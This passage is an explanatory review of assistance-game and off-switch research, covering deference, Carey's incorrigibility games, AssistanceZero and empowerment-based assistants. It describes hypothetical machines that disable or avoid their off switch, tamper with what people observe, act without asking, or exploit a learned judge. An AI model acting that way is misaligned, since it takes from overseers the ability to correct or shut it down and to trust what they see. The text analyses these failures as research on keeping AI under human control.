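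Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a machine more uncertain about the objective than the evidence justifies makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The extra uncertainty, which a designer might want as a safeguard, also gives no protection if the machine can learn about the objective in some other way, because it might then disable its off switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

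Russell cites a broader result that a machine that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to people, given certain assumptions about its prior. In the off-switch game, this is because doing nothing is always an option and is worth 0, so a machine that calculates expected value correctly never chooses anything worth less on average. This supports the comparative claim only on average, so individuals can still lose. In the example, a person who errs 20% of the time approves a harmful action in 8% of cases.

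The result depends on the machine getting the calculation right. This requires that the person knows the objective, that the machine has an adequate model of the person, and that the machine's prior includes the truth. Even then, the result shows that people are better off only if the objective is their welfare.

### People who don't know everything

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies machines that help simulated people who are still learning their own preferences by trying different options, as someone new to a town learns which restaurants they like. Assistance reduced regret for most kinds of learner when the machine had the right model of how they learned. When the machine assumed that learners already knew what they wanted and made only random errors, the learners could end up worse off than with no assistance.

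People may also know what they want but lack facts that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. The code works on only one of two versions of the user's operating system. The user knows which version the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code is for, but neither can tell the other. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

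| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve only when the computer runs version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational.

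Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. Between these extremes, giving the user more information or allowing a limited amount of communication can make the best assistant defer less often. Neither change lowers the expected payoff, so this isn't evidence that such assistants harm people. It does mean that being willing to be switched off is different from tending to benefit people, and a developer who wants both may have to give up some of one.

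Unequal information also weakens the argument that assistance games remove deception. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines interference as an action that gives the person less informative observations than another available action would. Garber and colleagues cite work showing that assistance games can encourage machines to tamper with what people observe, even though the machine and the person share an objective.

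### Machines that misread people

Even if Alice judges perfectly, Rob may misunderstand her. Neth imagines a noisy connection over which Rob sometimes hears "yes" as "no". Mishearing Alice affects the calculation just as a mistake by her would, so in the hotel example Rob should stop asking if he mishears her more than about 1.2% of the time. If he overestimates how often he mishears her, he will stop asking too soon.

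Neth also questions whether machines will always have reason to learn. The argument for deferring resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. A machine designed to give extra weight to the worst case may reject free information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so real machines will only approximate it. Neth argues that any chance of updating incorrectly makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation. This rules out a guarantee that machines will always accept free information, but it doesn't show that such situations are common.

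Benavoli and colleagues prove that if people make mistakes because their reasoning is limited, a machine will remain under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want. Many current systems don't meet this condition, because their reward models give each reply a single score with no measure of uncertainty.

They also show that the way developers collect data can make people look less reliable than they are. Someone who has to choose between two replies she can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A machine built on the assumption that she can rank everything will treat the reversal as irrational and have less reason to defer to her. Letting her answer that she can't compare the replies would avoid this.

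### Errors the machine doesn't know about

Uncertainty protects people only from mistakes to which the machine assigns some probability. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a series of games in which the machine's uncertainty does not cover a programming error.

In the basic game, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The person knows which value is correct, but the machine assigns them equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, in which case the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person tells it about θ.

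In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the person loses on average however well they give instructions. Adding an off switch makes no difference, because the faulty machine assigns a higher value to carrying on than to shutting down.

Carey then considers ways to repair the game:

- *Forcing the machine to obey a shutdown order* raises the expected value to 0.9, if the person asks for the safe action and shuts the machine down when it does something else. But if the machine can avoid the situation in which the order takes effect, the faulty version will do so.
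- *Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down* makes the correct version shut down too, so it achieves nothing.
- *Compensating the machine for whatever it expects to lose by shutting down* works if avoiding the switch has a small cost, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small gain.

The theorems about deference assume that the machine's beliefs about the objective are correct, so they don't apply to these games. Carey accepts that designers could deal with the sign error by including its possibility in the prior. But Carey argues that a machine can't reason about every possible value and every possible world, so its designers will have to use approximations that may contain other errors.

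These games show that an off switch can fail, but not how often, because the 10% chance of a sign error and the loss of 50 are invented. The objection is still serious, because people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong. If the machine's obedience depends on its model of people's objective, one fault can both cause the harmful behaviour and disable the protection against it. Carey therefore recommends shutdown mechanisms that depend on fewer things working correctly, such as one small module that engineers have checked thoroughly.

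Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of success at a task could outweigh disobeying one. To deal with Carey's later games, the priority would also have to cover anything the machine does to stop the instruction from taking effect. *Human Control* (2023) identifies four conditions that together are enough to make an assistance-game machine shut down appropriately. These include the machine being able to control whether it shuts down, people never requesting an unnecessary shutdown, and the machine knowing what those people have observed.

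### Objectives that aren't welfare

In an assistance game, "value to humans" means value according to θ. The theorems therefore support a conclusion about welfare only where there is separate evidence that people want what is good for them.

The usual model also treats θ as fixed. The open problems Russell lists include changing preferences, the preferences of evil individuals, and conflicts between people.

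### A building assistant

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals, based on the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint, helped by an assistant that can't see the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

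A widely used training method, proximal policy optimisation, produced assistants that did almost nothing. Most of the blocks they placed early in training were wrong, so they learned not to place any. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might obstruct the person to place more blocks itself.

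The paper's method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to plan ahead, with a search method adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero.

The assistant also needed simulated people to train with. Models that assumed near-optimal behaviour had completed about 80% of a house after three minutes, while real people had completed 25%. Laidlaw and colleagues got a closer match by combining planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions with five people. This model had completed 26% in the same time.

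With this simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built about a quarter of each house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced them only to 241. Real people then built the same house several times, alone and with the help of each assistant or an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert human. When someone removed a block from a wall that was too tall, AssistanceZero could infer the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

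This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant in a complex environment, even with an imperfect model of people. The reduction in actions is particularly convincing because it doesn't depend on approval. But the experiment kept the other assumptions. Participants had an exact blueprint, and the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior suited them well. The researchers also didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, partly because raters would struggle to judge a single small action, such as a step to the left.

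Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a task the chatbot can't see, and another would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would then have a reason to ask questions, and fooling the simulated user wouldn't earn a reward. But the judge's verdicts would be a learned objective, and strong optimisation could exploit their errors.

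### Learning over many rounds

A designer may not know which preferences are likely, or people's preferences may vary from one occasion to the next. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant interacting over T rounds. In each round, the person knows their current preference and acts. The assistant sees only the action, responds, and then observes the reward they both receive.

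The researchers give learning methods for the person and the assistant that need no prior. Together, the two earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is about 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds. If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall grows only in proportion to √T, so it is about 0.01 per round after the same number of rounds.

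The 63% is the best that any efficient method can guarantee, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. It may not be enough to show that the person does better with the assistant than alone. If the best pair of policies would earn 100 and the person would earn 70 alone, a guarantee of 63 means the assistant could still make things worse.

The theorem also requires the person to follow a specified learning method, which few real users would do. The assistant has to observe the true reward after every round, although measuring whether people have benefited is usually the hard part. Preferences can vary, for example with the weather, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the first round, so nothing the assistant does can influence them. The guarantee therefore does not cover someone whose tastes change because of a feed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning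 has fundamental limits when preferences can respond to earlier rounds.

### Learning the goal in one round

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify games in which a machine can learn the goal from a single action. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. The person's next block has to go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B.

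A robot using standard IRL assumes that someone building shape B is equally likely to choose either position. If it initially gives shape A probability b, seeing a block at the side raises this to 2b/(1 + b). Starting from 25%, the probability rises only to 40%, so the robot finishes shape B. Seeing a block on top makes it certain that the person wants shape B. A person who wants shape A therefore can't stop the robot from building the wrong shape.

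Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that people choose informative actions. Someone who wanted shape B would put the block on top, because this removes all doubt, so the robot infers that a block at the side means shape A. The person can therefore get either shape, whatever the robot initially believed. The researchers prove that in games where each goal has its own identifying action, this reasoning gives the best solution to the whole game and is easy to compute.

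The theorem avoids the long calculations that assistance games usually require. It still assumes that the person knows the goal, that the true goal is among those the robot considers, and that the person and the robot know the same prior. The robot also depends on people acting in ways that reveal their goal. For example, if 25% of people want shape A and 75% want shape B, the robot relies on a person's actions to tell which shape that person wants.

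| | Standard robot builds the right shape | Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot builds the right shape |
|---|---|---|
| People choose informative actions | 75% | 100% |
| People who want shape B choose either position at random | 75% | 62.5% |

The new robot does worse in the second row because half of those who want shape B put their block at the side, and it wrongly infers that they want shape A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the concern that such robots are more sensitive to assumptions about people, but argue that the robots give people more control whether or not those assumptions are accurate. Someone who understands the robot would gain that control, but someone who doesn't might get the wrong shape more often.

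### Expanding what people can do

A machine could also try to help people achieve whatever they want without inferring what that is. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes that an assistant should maximise a person's empowerment, meaning how much the person's actions influence what happens later. The measure is the mutual information between the person's current action, a, and a later state of the world, s⁺:

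I(a; s⁺) = the average of log₂[P(s⁺ | a) / P(s⁺)]

Suppose someone at a crossroads is equally likely to take any of four paths, each leading to a different place. Their choice of path gives 2 bits of information about where they end up. If fallen trees force them back to the crossroads whichever path they try, it gives 0 bits. An assistant that clears the trees increases the person's empowerment without knowing where they want to go.

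An earlier method, *AvE* (2020), added a measure of empowerment to an assistant's ordinary reward. The 2024 method instead measures the influence people have through their actual behaviour and sums it over time. It outperformed earlier methods on synthetic benchmarks and worked in the cooking game Overcooked. Russell notes that if an assistance-game machine has no information about someone's preferences, it will also tend to expand what that person can do, so empowerment may be a sensible default until the machine learns more.

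*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also proves that, over a long enough period, greater empowerment raises a lower limit on the average reward people achieve. The proof assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, that every state is reachable, and that people's possible objectives are spread evenly over all states of the world. The last assumption is unrealistic, because hardly anyone wants their house to flood. The reward itself may not rise when its lower limit does, so the theorem doesn't show that people do better with the assistant than without it.

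Some influence is bad for the person who has it. If someone is equally likely to press any of three useful buttons, each with a different effect, they have about 1.6 bits of empowerment. Adding a fourth button that floods the house raises this to 2 bits if they press all four equally often. Under the 2024 measure, a button that nobody presses adds nothing, but one that people press by mistake still counts.

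A developer who builds an assistant to maximise a person's empowerment does not have to infer that person's objective, but must still assume that having more control makes people better off. That assumption is often plausible, especially for someone whose disability limits what they can do. It is less plausible for someone who asks an assistant to block gambling sites, because they have decided they would be better off with fewer options.
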